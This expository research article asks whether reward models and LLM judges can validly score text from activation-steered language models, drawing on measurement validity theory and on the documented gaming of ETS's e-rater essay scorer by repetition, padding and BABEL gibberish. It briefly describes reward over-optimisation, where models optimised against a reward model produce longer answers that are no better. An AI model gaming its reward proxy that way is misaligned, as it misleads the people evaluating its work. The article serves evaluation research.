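# Can reward models and LLM judges be trusted to score text from models whose activations have been altered?

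## What judges measure and how steering changes the text

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it generates a response. Researchers use it to push a model toward a topic, tone or persona without retraining it, and to test theories about what the activations represent. They then need to know whether the steering worked and whether the text is still good. Human graders are slow and cost money, so researchers usually use a learned judge, meaning any trained system that scores text. The judge may be a reward model, which gives a response a single number estimating how much people would like it, or an LLM judge, a general language model that grades text against a rubric. Some experiments use a smaller classifier trained to detect one quality, such as toxicity.

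Developers build and check these judges mostly on ordinary text, written by people or by unaltered models. A steered model often writes ordinary text too, but it can also repeat one word until it hits the length limit, return to the same concept in every answer, or state falsehoods in fluent prose. If the judge scores such text inaccurately, the experiment's conclusion can be wrong, and researchers can't detect the error from the scores alone.

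### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. From its final value the model derives probabilities for the next token. Steering steps in partway up the stack and shifts the vector. The model's parameters stay fixed, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) stresses in its definition, and the remaining layers process the shifted vector as they would any other. In words:

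new activation = old activation + strength × vector

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write this as $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$ in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (2, 1), and the steering vector were (0.5, −1). At strength 2, the new activation is (3, −1). At strength 10, it is (7, −9), which may be far from any activation the later layers received in training.

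Researchers usually get the vector by taking a difference of means, which *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls the most widely used method. They collect texts that show the property and texts that lack it, run both sets through the model, average each set's activations at the chosen layer, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages are (3, 1) and (2.5, 2), the vector is the (0.5, −1) above. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a simpler version with a single pair of prompts, one for the wanted property (such as love) and one for its opposite (hate). Fan and colleagues averaged over 50 examples on each side. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the sets, including unwanted ones. If the cheerful examples are also longer than the gloomy ones, the "cheerfulness" vector may partly encode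 length. For this reason, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, wrote their 100 pairs to differ mainly in the target property.

How much steering changes the text depends heavily on its strength. Fan and colleagues generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts, and had an LLM judge label each response under-steered, successful or over-steered. For the prompt "What is machine learning?" and the concept "response contains emojis", an under-steered response is a plain definition, a successful one adds an emoji or two, and an over-steered one is only a row of emojis. As strength rose, the under-steered share steadily fell and the over-steered share steadily grew, so the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all the strengths tried, the success rate ranged from about 11% to 23%, depending on the model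 and the kind of vector.

That curve is based on an LLM judge's scores, so relying on it alone would be circular. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in news summaries without an LLM judge, by counting repeated word pairs and measuring overlap with reference summaries. When they steered the sentiment of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, overlap with the references stayed steady for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell beyond that range. With a toxicity vector, it dropped sharply once strength passed 1. Above 2, every model they tried got substantially worse, inventing facts and eventually repeating itself in loops. These numbers do not transfer between experiments, because strength has no common unit. In the study by Fan and colleagues, vectors taken from a trained classifier needed about twenty times the strength of difference-of-means vectors to have a comparable effect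 on two of the three models.

### How a judge arrives at a score

Reward models learn from comparisons. People see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, and developers collect many thousands of such choices. The standard recipe, set out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), takes a language model and attaches a small linear layer that turns its internal vector at the last token into one number, the score $r$. It then assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference, under which the chance that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

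$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.13 when the response people chose leads by 2, and 2.13 when the one they rejected leads by 2, so training shifts the parameters until chosen responses mostly score higher.

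Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3.1 for a steered response is meaningful only when compared with another response's score. The loss also includes only the pairs that people compared. If none of those pairs contained a response stuck in a loop, the score of a looping response depends entirely on how the model generalizes from other text. That score could be very low, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

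An LLM judge needs no such training, only a prompt. The best-known prompt comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants, and is reprinted in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It has the judge compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its comparison briefly, and then output A, B or a tie. It also includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", but this doesn't guarantee that the judge will ignore length. Other prompts have the judge grade one response at a time. The one in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) provides the instruction, the response and a rubric, and the judge writes feedback followed by a whole number from 0 to 4. Single-response grading suits steering experiments because it gives a separate score at each steering strength.

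Experimenters can also write the known failures of steering into the rubric. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) includes a judge prompt that does this, with a scale from 0 to 3. A response scores 0 if it contains a mechanical loop of three or more repetitions, gibberish, a sudden switch of language or plain nonsense. The judge must ignore swearing and hostility, so a rude answer that is grammatical and on topic still scores high. Many judge prompts lack such a narrow, explicit definition of what the score should measure.

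### What it means for a score to be valid

In educational testing, the quality that a score should measure, such as fluency or truthfulness, is called the construct. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defined validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. On this definition, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score rather than of the test itself. The same judge, with the same prompt, can therefore be valid for ranking two chatbots but invalid for ranking two steering strengths. Messick held that each new setting requires data to show whether a score keeps its meaning.

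Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that an assessment is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct, as when a truthfulness judge responds to confident wording without checking any facts. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct raises or lowers the score. For example, needlessly hard reading in a test of subject knowledge makes poor readers' scores too low, while pupils who already know the passage in a reading test get scores that are "invalidly high". Similarly, if a helpfulness judge adds points for length, any steering vector that lengthens answers will raise their scores, even if the answers are no more helpful.

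People disagree about what counts as irrelevant, as Messick also warned. The row of emojis is a complete success if the construct is "the response contains emojis", but a complete failure if it is "a useful answer that contains emojis". Even a very good judge can't determine which of the two the experimenter meant.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, applied this tradition to LLM judges. They reviewed commonly cited work and identified four assumptions behind it: that LLM judges can stand in for human ones, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. They checked these assumptions against seven components of construct validity. Researchers rely most on convergent validity, which a judge has when its scores correlate with another accepted measure, here human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings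 may themselves be poor, and that a correlation doesn't show which part of the human judgment the judge has matched. They also find discriminant validity weak, because judges conflate separate qualities, so that a fluency score partly reflects relevance.

Their most telling example is SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries that many researchers use to validate judges. The original raters saw five summaries side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, defined as whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Three later groups of LLM-judge researchers also reported on "fluency", but one wrote its own definition and used a scale of 1 to 3, another gave no definition, and the third kept the original wording but described the lowest grade as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Even the original definition is awkward for steered text, because a response that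 repeats one well-formed sentence twenty times still consists entirely of well-formed sentences.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper that rests on other people's experiments. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turned part of the same complaint into a measurement. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that quality. They call the rates at which a judge does these S and R. A judge that gives every text the same grade scores 1 on S and 0 on R, so a high S alone is little evidence that a judge is valid. Across seven judges and four domains, with settings chosen so that S was at least 0.90, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, which shows that judges can be stable and still miss most of the edits that should change their verdicts. These judges were assessing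 whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, though, and a broken sentence is surely easier to notice than an overconfident one.

### The right score stays fixed while the mix of texts moves

A judge receives a prompt, a response and perhaps the name of the target concept, but not the activations, the steering vector or the steering strength. If a steered model and an unsteered one write the same answer to the same prompt, that answer deserves the same grade for fluency, relevance and factual accuracy, though not necessarily for sincerity, which also depends on the writer. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) builds this into its diagram of the judging process, where the choice of model affects the correct label only through the response. The judge's own grade for that answer also stays the same, apart from random variation between runs. Steering therefore changes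 how often each kind of text occurs, but not what grade a given text deserves or how the judge grades it.

That is enough to do damage. Take invented numbers: a judge grades 95% of ordinary text correctly but only 60% of degenerate text, meaning text that has collapsed into repetition or incoherence. If 5% of the responses are degenerate, overall accuracy is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%.

Now raise the strength until half the responses are degenerate:

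0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 60% = 77.5%.

The judge is the same for both batches, but an experimenter who measured its accuracy as 93% on the first batch and reported that figure for the second would overstate its accuracy by almost sixteen points.

These errors distort a comparison more than a general loss of accuracy would, because they mostly go in one direction. If all the ordinary text deserves a pass and all the degenerate text deserves a fail, steering lowers the true pass rate from 95% to 50%, a fall of 45 points. The judge passes 95% of the ordinary text and wrongly passes 40% of the degenerate text, so it reports 92.25% before steering and 67.5% after, a fall of under 25 points. The reported fall understates the harm done by steering by nearly half, and collecting more responses would not correct it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents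 a real case of the same problem in a system where several AI agents work together. The judge counted any false statement, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake, when the study wanted only falsehoods that the agent itself asserted. The gap between the two counts varied with the experimental treatment, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise.

When a judge's error rates are known, the true pass rate can be calculated from the reported one. Subtracting the 40% rate of wrong passes from the reported 67.5%, then dividing by 0.55 (95% plus 60%, minus 1), gives the true 50%. The divisor is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Comparing models this way requires the judge's error rates to be the same for all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions and found that one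 judge had a J of 0.181 on one model's answers and 0.528 on another's. Applying one model's error rates to both could even reverse which model appeared better, with a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer. Neither model was steered, and a model at steering strength 1 may well differ from the same model at strength 5 by more than those two did.

Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change in frequency while the right answer for each input stays the same. Researchers can then reweight old labelled examples to predict performance on the new mix. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this. The right label for a given text must not change, and here it doesn't. The old examples must also cover the kinds of text that now occur, and steering makes this condition harder to meet. If a check on 100 ordinary responses includes only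 five degenerate texts, that is far too few to estimate that 60% precisely. If it includes none, reweighting cannot help.

### Unusual text, misleading surfaces and selection

The accuracy example treats the judge's mistakes as given, but they can arise in situations that call for different suspicions.

Some steered text is merely unusual. A recipe that keeps returning to suspension bridges resembles little in the judge's training or validation data. The judge may score it too harshly or too leniently, and we can't predict which. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a related hazard under Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the "extremal" form, optimisation pushes a system out of the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. A large enough steering vector can push text out of that range without any optimisation.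 Because nobody has designed the text to exploit the judge's weaknesses, the judge's errors won't necessarily favour the result the experimenter wants.

Misleading surface features are harder to spot. In ordinary writing, length, tidy formatting and correct grammar tend to accompany knowledge and effort, so a judge can score well by relying on them, as essay-scoring programs long have. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model learns to use length as a clue, and optimizing for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. A steering vector can break such a link directly, by changing only the surface or ruining only the substance. The text may still look normal, so a filter for strange text would miss it. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary text gives limited protection,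 since Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

Selection by the judge adds another bias. Steering experiments routinely try many vectors and strengths and keep the one that scored highest, and that score partly reflects quality and partly reflects errors in its favour. The invented judge above passes each degenerate response with 40% probability, so the chance that it passes at least one of five independent responses is 92%. If only the passing response is reported, a setting that produces only broken text looks like a success. The same selection pressure, applied to a reward model through training, produces reward over-optimisation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges of harmful text, found that accuracy was near chance on text unlike the judges' validation text, and that false positives accumulated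 wherever a judge selected the text.

These problems can easily occur together in one experiment. Strong steering produces odd text, some of which still looks convincing, and the search over steering strengths then selects the cases that the judge got wrong.

### Reasons to expect the judges to cope

Much steered text reads like ordinary text. Summaries steered for sentiment within the moderate range that Braun and colleagues found scored about as well as unsteered ones, so a judge that works on ordinary summaries ought to work on them too. Landesberg and Narayan provide some support from unsteered models. They fitted a correction to a judge's scores on one model's answers, using GPT-5's grades as the truth. The correction carried over to a near-copy of the model, a premium model and a version with a different prompt, but it failed for a model set up to be unhelpful, whose corrected scores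 were 0.31 too high on average. Such a correction may likewise hold under light steering but fail under heavy steering.

LLM judges have another advantage over reward models trained only on pairs of decent answers. The language models behind them were trained on a lot of broken text from the web, including spam, garbled pages and machine output, and a word repeated forty times is an obvious defect. The 60% in the worked example may be far too pessimistic for a strong model with a rubric that mentions loops.

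Direct checks on steered text also show that LLM judges agree with people, at least on coarse categories. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a Llama judge sorted responses into normal, on-concept and corrupted, and matched a human annotator 94% of the time. Fan and colleagues compared their judge's three labels with human ones on 600 responses and got a kappa of 0.83 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). Agreement is lower on finer judgments. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) checked an LLM judge against people on 100 steered texts and found 99% agreement on sentiment, 97% on topic and 73% on fluency, which the judge graded from 1 to 5. The annotators marked whether they agreed with the judge's grade, which probably raises agreement, so the 73% may be too high. The lower agreement matters because fluency is one of the first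 things an experimenter needs to check when increasing the steering strength.

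## E-rater and essays written to fool it

Computers were grading essays long before anyone steered a language model, and testing researchers have documented in some detail how bad essays earned good grades. The best-known case is e-rater, the scoring engine that Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. ETS is the American organisation behind the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. E-rater's mistakes are unusually easy to trace because it is far simpler than a reward model or an LLM judge, and ETS has described which features it measures and how they are weighted.

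### How e-rater turns an essay into a number

Ellis Page, who developed computer essay scoring in the 1960s, accepted that a computer couldn't judge meaning directly. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes the 1966 article in which Page named the two things a scoring program has to connect. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a grader cares about, such as diction, and a "prox" is something measurable that approximates it. A computer can't tell whether a word is apt, but it can count the words in an essay that aren't on a list of common words, and a student with good diction will probably use more of them. Page's trin is roughly what Messick called the construct, and most people now call a prox a proxy.

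The first e-rater used more than 60 proxies and let a statistical procedure pick the most predictive ones. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2*, describe a leaner version with ten:

| Quality | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Detected faults per word, on a logarithmic scale |
| Organization | How many parts of a standard five-paragraph essay are present |
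| Development | Average length of those parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are |
| Word length | Average number of characters per word |
| Vocabulary for the topic (two features) | Similarity to the words in essays that people graded from 1 to 6 |

To find the parts of an essay, a separate program, trained on essays that people had annotated, labels stretches of text as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. E-rater then combines the ten features in a weighted sum:

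$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k z_k$$

Here $z_k$ is how many standard deviations the essay's value on feature $k$ lies above or below the average, and $w_k$ is that feature's weight. The constants $a$ and $b$ shift and stretch the result so that the scores have the same average and spread as a single human grader's. The weights can come from a regression that predicts human grades, or from expert judgment. In Attali and Burstein's regressions, organization and development generally had the largest weights, and the two features for topic vocabulary had a combined weight of 15% on average. No term in the sum measures whether an argument is sound or whether a sentence is meaningful.

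Because the formula is a sum, a surplus on one feature can make up for a shortage on another, and there is no limit to how much the surplus can add. Suppose vocabulary has a weight of 0.1. An essay one standard deviation above average on vocabulary gains 0.1 before scaling, and an essay six standard deviations above average gains 0.6, even if no student has ever written one like it.

### What happened when people tried to mislead it

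In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited people to try to fool an early version of e-rater. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014) summarise the study in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*. The 27 writers included linguistics professors, students and ETS assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, they had to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer was attempting, then graded the essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6.

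Inflating a score was much easier than deflating one. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did, compared with only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. Eight of the inflated scores beat the readers' average by two points or more. The most successful trick was simply to write a few paragraphs and repeat them several times. Repeating one paragraph with a reworded first sentence and some shuffling also worked well. Other writers rambled or used faulty logic while keeping the relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

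Some of this inflation may be purely statistical, because e-rater at that time gave fewer very high and very low scores than people did and so would have pulled any terrible essay up toward the middle of the scale. But that can't explain the worst cases, in which essays that repeated whole paragraphs got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers, according to an annotated bibliography by the National Council of Teachers of English.

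The formulas of the later version show one way pasting can help. E-rater adds one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. An essay with four grammar errors in 250 words therefore has an error rate of 5/250, or 0.020. Pasting in a second copy of the whole essay lowers the rate to 9/500, or 0.018. If the essay has no errors, the rate halves, from 0.004 to 0.002. The effect is small, and the version that Powers and colleagues tested used other formulas, but it shows how length can affect a feature that its designers tried to make independent of length.

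E-rater scored within one point of the human readers on about 65% of these 63 essays, compared with 93% of ordinary GRE essays in a separate study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, also summarised by Wendler and Bridgeman. The human readers agreed with each other to within a point on 99% of the ordinary essays and 92% of the tricky ones. Their scores for the tricky essays correlated at 0.82 with each other, but only at about 0.4 with e-rater's. The sample is small, and people who know the scoring method aren't typical examinees. Still, the readers' agreement with each other suggests that the essays weren't simply hard to grade.

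ETS responded by adding filters. Later versions of e-rater flag heavily repeated text and send the essay straight to a person.

### Longer words and memorised text

A student in an exam is more likely to try something subtler, such as swapping ordinary words for impressive ones. Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) simulated this in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* by having a program replace up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. This is decent evidence that light tampering gains little. Perelman objects that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words, and a determined student could memorise far more.

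Memorised prose is a more serious problem. Coached examinees sometimes memorise stock sentences, often called shell language, that suit almost any question, and fill in a few words about the topic. Such writing can be grammatical, well organised and nearly empty. Perelman recalls a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College, decades earlier, whose writers had all tried to sound coherent by using "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. Human readers spotted the pattern at once, but a program that gives credit for transition words may well reward it.

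Something similar may have happened on a large scale in the GRE. Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. The gap didn't appear in other Asian countries, or even in Taiwan, where examinees speak the same language. In a passage that Perelman quotes, ETS researchers suggested as a possible explanation that coaching schools in mainland China had students memorise large chunks of text. A human rater who noticed that the text was slightly off topic would mark it down, while e-rater would credit its grammar and structure. Later ETS work also found that e-rater was too lenient on language errors and overvalued long essays. If the memorisation explanation is right, it matters more than the experts' tricks, because these were real candidates, many of whom may not have known how e-rater worked.

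ETS chose a "check score" rule for the GRE over averaging e-rater's scores with human ones. One person grades the essay, and e-rater's score is used only to detect a disagreement. If the two scores differ, a second person reads the essay, and the final score comes entirely from people.

### Measuring how easily a scorer can be gamed

Stunts by experts show that a weakness exists, but they don't give a number that one can compare across scoring systems. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a way to get one, using short factual answers instead of essays. They took real answers, altered them with a program that imitated a gaming strategy, and scored both versions. An ETS patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines to gaming*, sets out the arithmetic. For $N$ answers $R_1,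 \dots, R_N$ and an alteration $s$, the susceptibility is the average rise in score:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \text{Score}(R_i)\big]$$

The patent gives results for three scoring engines on ten questions. The alterations were repeating the answer up to two extra times, adding 15 or 30 words from the question, and adding 5 to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. Each could be left out, which made 54 combinations. On four of the ten questions, the best combination raised one engine's scores by more than a point on average. Repeating the answer two extra times, with no other alteration, raised the same engine's scores by only 0.18 points. The other two engines resisted repetition better, but all three gave some credit for words copied from the question. Cahill and colleagues report that Higgins and Heilman concluded that an engine's susceptibility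 has to be measured because nobody can predict it from the design alone.

The method needs no human graders, since whoever designs the alteration already knows that it adds nothing. It resembles the stability rate S from Chen and colleagues, which also checks whether a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter. But a $\Gamma$ of zero is a lenient standard here, because an answer with thirty stray words added at the end is surely worse than the original and should score lower. The method also tests only the alterations someone thought to include, so an engine can do well on all of them and still fail on a different trick.

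### BABEL

Companies that sell automated scoring, such as Measurement Inc., commonly argue that a student would have to be a sophisticated writer to produce prose with complex syntax and false content. Les Perelman, who had directed writing programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to test whether a computer program could do it instead. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, over four weekly meetings. Given one to three keywords, BABEL produces several paragraphs of long, rare words in sentences that mostly look grammatical. One essay includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

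The team submitted BABEL's essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater to score them. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists the scores and word counts of 38 essays. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. The site's comments on top-scoring essays included praise for "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

The list also amounts to an accidental experiment on length. The essays are all equally meaningless, so whatever made their scores differ, it wasn't the quality of the argument. Grouping them by word count gives this:

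| Length | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 540 words | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 540 to 949 words | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 950 words or more | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 5.7 |

Perelman made the longer essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and randomly interleaving their paragraphs. These essays scored about a point and a half higher than the shortest texts, though a human reader would presumably find them no better than either of the texts they combined. E-rater rejected only one essay, a 1,071-word submission that exceeded the site's limit, giving it a zero and a warning about its length.

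E-rater's grammar scoring was also lenient. BABEL's output contains obvious errors, including "a affirmation" and "enlightenmented". Perelman cites earlier studies in which the classroom version of e-rater detected only about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors, so even its proxies for correctness measured only part of correctness.

### ETS's detector and Perelman's reply

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the BABEL experiment on a much larger scale. They generated over 100,000 essays for 100 questions from five ETS writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and its filters flagged none of them. A 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammaticality, scored many of the essays lower, often at 3. But the scores didn't change on a task that asks examinees to compare two sources, and by Perelman's reading almost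 all of those were 5s.

The researchers then built a detector for BABEL essays. They paired these essays with real ones written in good faith, meaning that a student had tried to answer the question and had received a human score above zero. They chose the real essays so that e-rater's scores had a similar distribution in both groups, so the detector couldn't succeed just by picking out high scorers. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, on e-rater's own features. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays held back from training.

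The detector needed no information about the text that e-rater didn't already extract. For each feature, Cahill and colleagues computed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two groups have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions don't overlap. It was 1.00 for vocabulary sophistication on all five tasks, and at least 0.97 for average word length. No student used words as rare as BABEL's. In a weighted sum like e-rater's, rarer words can only add points, whereas a decision tree can learn that rare words are a good sign up to some level and a sign of fraud beyond it.

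To check whether the detector accuses honest students, the researchers ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. Their summary reports 76 flags, but their table of results adds up to 90, of which 76 came from the task on comparing sources. Even 90 is only about one essay in 4,800. Human graders had already given 58 of those 90 essays a zero or declared them unscorable, and had given 31 a score of 1 and one a score of 2. A flag only sends the essay to another person, so a mistaken flag does little harm. One flagged essay refers to the "perusing" passage where it plainly means the reading passage, as if someone had run ordinary sentences through a thesaurus. This is only one example, but it suggests that the detector can catch some human attempts at the same trick.

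Perelman argues that the detector solves no real problem, except perhaps one of public relations, because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can, however, memorise long words, pad their paragraphs and pair up redundant adverbs, and Perelman considers it almost certain that the detector would miss essays written that way. E-rater was also still giving gibberish a 5 on some tasks. Perelman concludes from this that e-rater doesn't measure writing in any reasonable sense, and that ETS should stop using it for tests with serious consequences.

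Perelman has the stronger argument about what e-rater's scores mean. The detector screens essays before e-rater scores them, but leaves the scoring formula unchanged. It was tested on essays from the same generator, and on the same questions, as its training essays. Its perfect result therefore shows that BABEL's output is easy to recognise, but provides very little evidence about other nonsense. Cahill and colleagues largely concede this. They write that essays mixing some nonsense with reasonable text would be harder to identify, that developers usually address gaming strategies one at a time as they are discovered, and that it is more important to build features for the parts of good writing that e-rater doesn't measure.

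Perelman's conclusion goes further than the evidence. Nobody in this exchange tested essays between those with ten swapped words, which hardly moved e-rater's scores, and total gibberish, which the detector caught every time. The claim that coached students would slip through is plausible, and the scores from mainland China support it, but it remains a prediction. A person also reads every GRE essay. Wendler and Bridgeman describe the final score as entirely human, while the 2020 ETS web page that Perelman quotes says that ETS averages the human and machine scores when they closely agree. Under either rule, a BABEL essay would get a low score from the human reader, the two scores would differ sharply, and a second person would read it. The case against e-rater is therefore very strong when it is the sole judge, but much weaker when it is used to double-check a human.

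Cahill and colleagues also tried a more general detector, which comes closer to measuring whether an essay makes sense. They represented each word by a vector learned from news text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096, and real essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups barely overlapped on four tasks, but they overlapped a good deal on the comparison of sources. An essay that repeats a single word would get the highest possible score, because every pair of words is identical. A filter that used low similarity to catch BABEL essays would therefore accept text from a model stuck in a loop, which is a problem for scoring steered text.

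### Why the agreement figures looked so good

E-rater compared well with human graders throughout this period. Burstein and Chodorow's *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* reports that e-rater agreed with human readers about 92% of the time on average, as often as two readers agreed with each other. In a later comparison on GRE issue essays, reported by Wendler and Bridgeman, a first human grader's scores correlated at 0.79 with e-rater's and at 0.74 with a second human's. Attali and Burstein looked at pupils who had written two essays. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the average of two human graders.

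There's no reason to doubt these numbers, but they come from essays by people who were, with few exceptions, trying to write well. Among such people, those who write long, well-organised essays with a wide vocabulary are mostly the ones who have something to say. A regression on their essays can't show whether human graders reward the vocabulary or the thinking behind it, because either one predicts the grade. Attali and Burstein point out that a program that only measures an essay's length can agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other, and that such a program is clearly not valid. Its scores would also be very consistent from one essay to the next, so reliability doesn't establish validity either.

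When ETS researchers added features for topic vocabulary to e-rater's general model, its agreement with human graders barely improved. Wendler and Bridgeman's volume infers that the graders didn't give much weight to content, but this is doubtful because content and form go together in good-faith essays. The extra features would add little even if the graders cared a great deal about content. The essays from the *Stumping E-Rater* study are a better test of this, because their writers deliberately separated content from form. Human readers marked down essays that had the right vocabulary but a hopeless argument, while e-rater often didn't.

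Overall averages would have hidden the problem even if the sample had included some cheats. Suppose that one GRE essay in a thousand came from someone as skilled at misleading e-rater as the writers whom Powers and colleagues recruited. If agreement within one point were 65% for those essays and 93% for the rest, the overall rate would be 92.97%, a drop too small for any validation study to detect. Averages also hid disagreements over honest essays. Besides overscoring candidates from mainland China, e-rater scored African American candidates lower than human graders did. Perelman suggests that this is because it detects non-standard verb forms much more reliably than missing articles. If so, scores depended partly on which errors were easy for the program to detect.

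One of the ordinary studies did suggest that e-rater was missing something. Powers and colleagues compared GRE essay scores with the grades that trained readers gave to the same students' coursework. The correlation with coursework grades was 0.31 for one human grader's scores, 0.38 for two graders' scores, and 0.24 for e-rater's. All three correlations are low, and the gap between e-rater and the human graders isn't dramatic, but it appeared as soon as researchers compared e-rater with something other than human grades for the same essays.

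Perelman explains the failure with an analogy. A visitor who finds a library with books along three walls of a house will reasonably guess that the owner is well read. The guess depends on how people normally come to have so many books, and it fails if a decorator bought them by the foot. E-rater's proxies depended in the same way on how students normally come to produce long essays and rare words. The essays that fooled it were produced in other ways: experts pasted paragraphs, coached candidates may have recited them, and BABEL drew words at random from a grammar. The proxies still measured the same features, but those features no longer indicated quality.

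A steered language model can also produce this kind of writing, because steering can ruin a text's substance while leaving its surface intact. The neural networks and language models that now do much of the essay grading learn their own proxies for quality instead of using a list of ten, so it's harder to predict which kinds of writing will make those proxies fail to match quality.

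## Newer essay graders under padding and off-topic text

Neural networks trained on graded essays agreed with human graders better than earlier programs had, and LLMs can now grade from written instructions alone. But e-rater had serious faults despite agreeing well with human graders, so the newer agreement figures don't show whether these graders still give points for pasted paragraphs, padding and nonsense.

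### Neural graders and word soup

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) built a standard set of tests for essay graders in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*. They started with 2,600 high-school students' answers to eight questions. The "add" tests inserted song lyrics, Wikipedia sentences, false statements or lines repeated from the answer itself. The "delete" tests removed the opening, the ending or random sentences, and the "modify" tests broke the grammar, swapped in ill-fitting synonyms or shuffled the sentences. These changes affected up to a quarter of the answer. The last test replaced the whole answer with a BABEL essay.

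The five graders tested, one feature-based and four neural, failed in very different ways. EASE, the feature-based grader, gave about 80% of the altered answers a higher score than the originals. LSTM-MoT, a neural grader, did so for fewer than one in ten. Another, Memory-Nets, raised about half the scores and lowered the rest, so it seemed to respond to the changes without consistently penalizing them. On a question marked from 1 to 6, BABEL's gibberish essays averaged 5.6 from a grader based on the language model BERT and 2.0 from one called SkipFlow. The BERT grader had built-in defences against shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays, but these evidently didn't help against gibberish.

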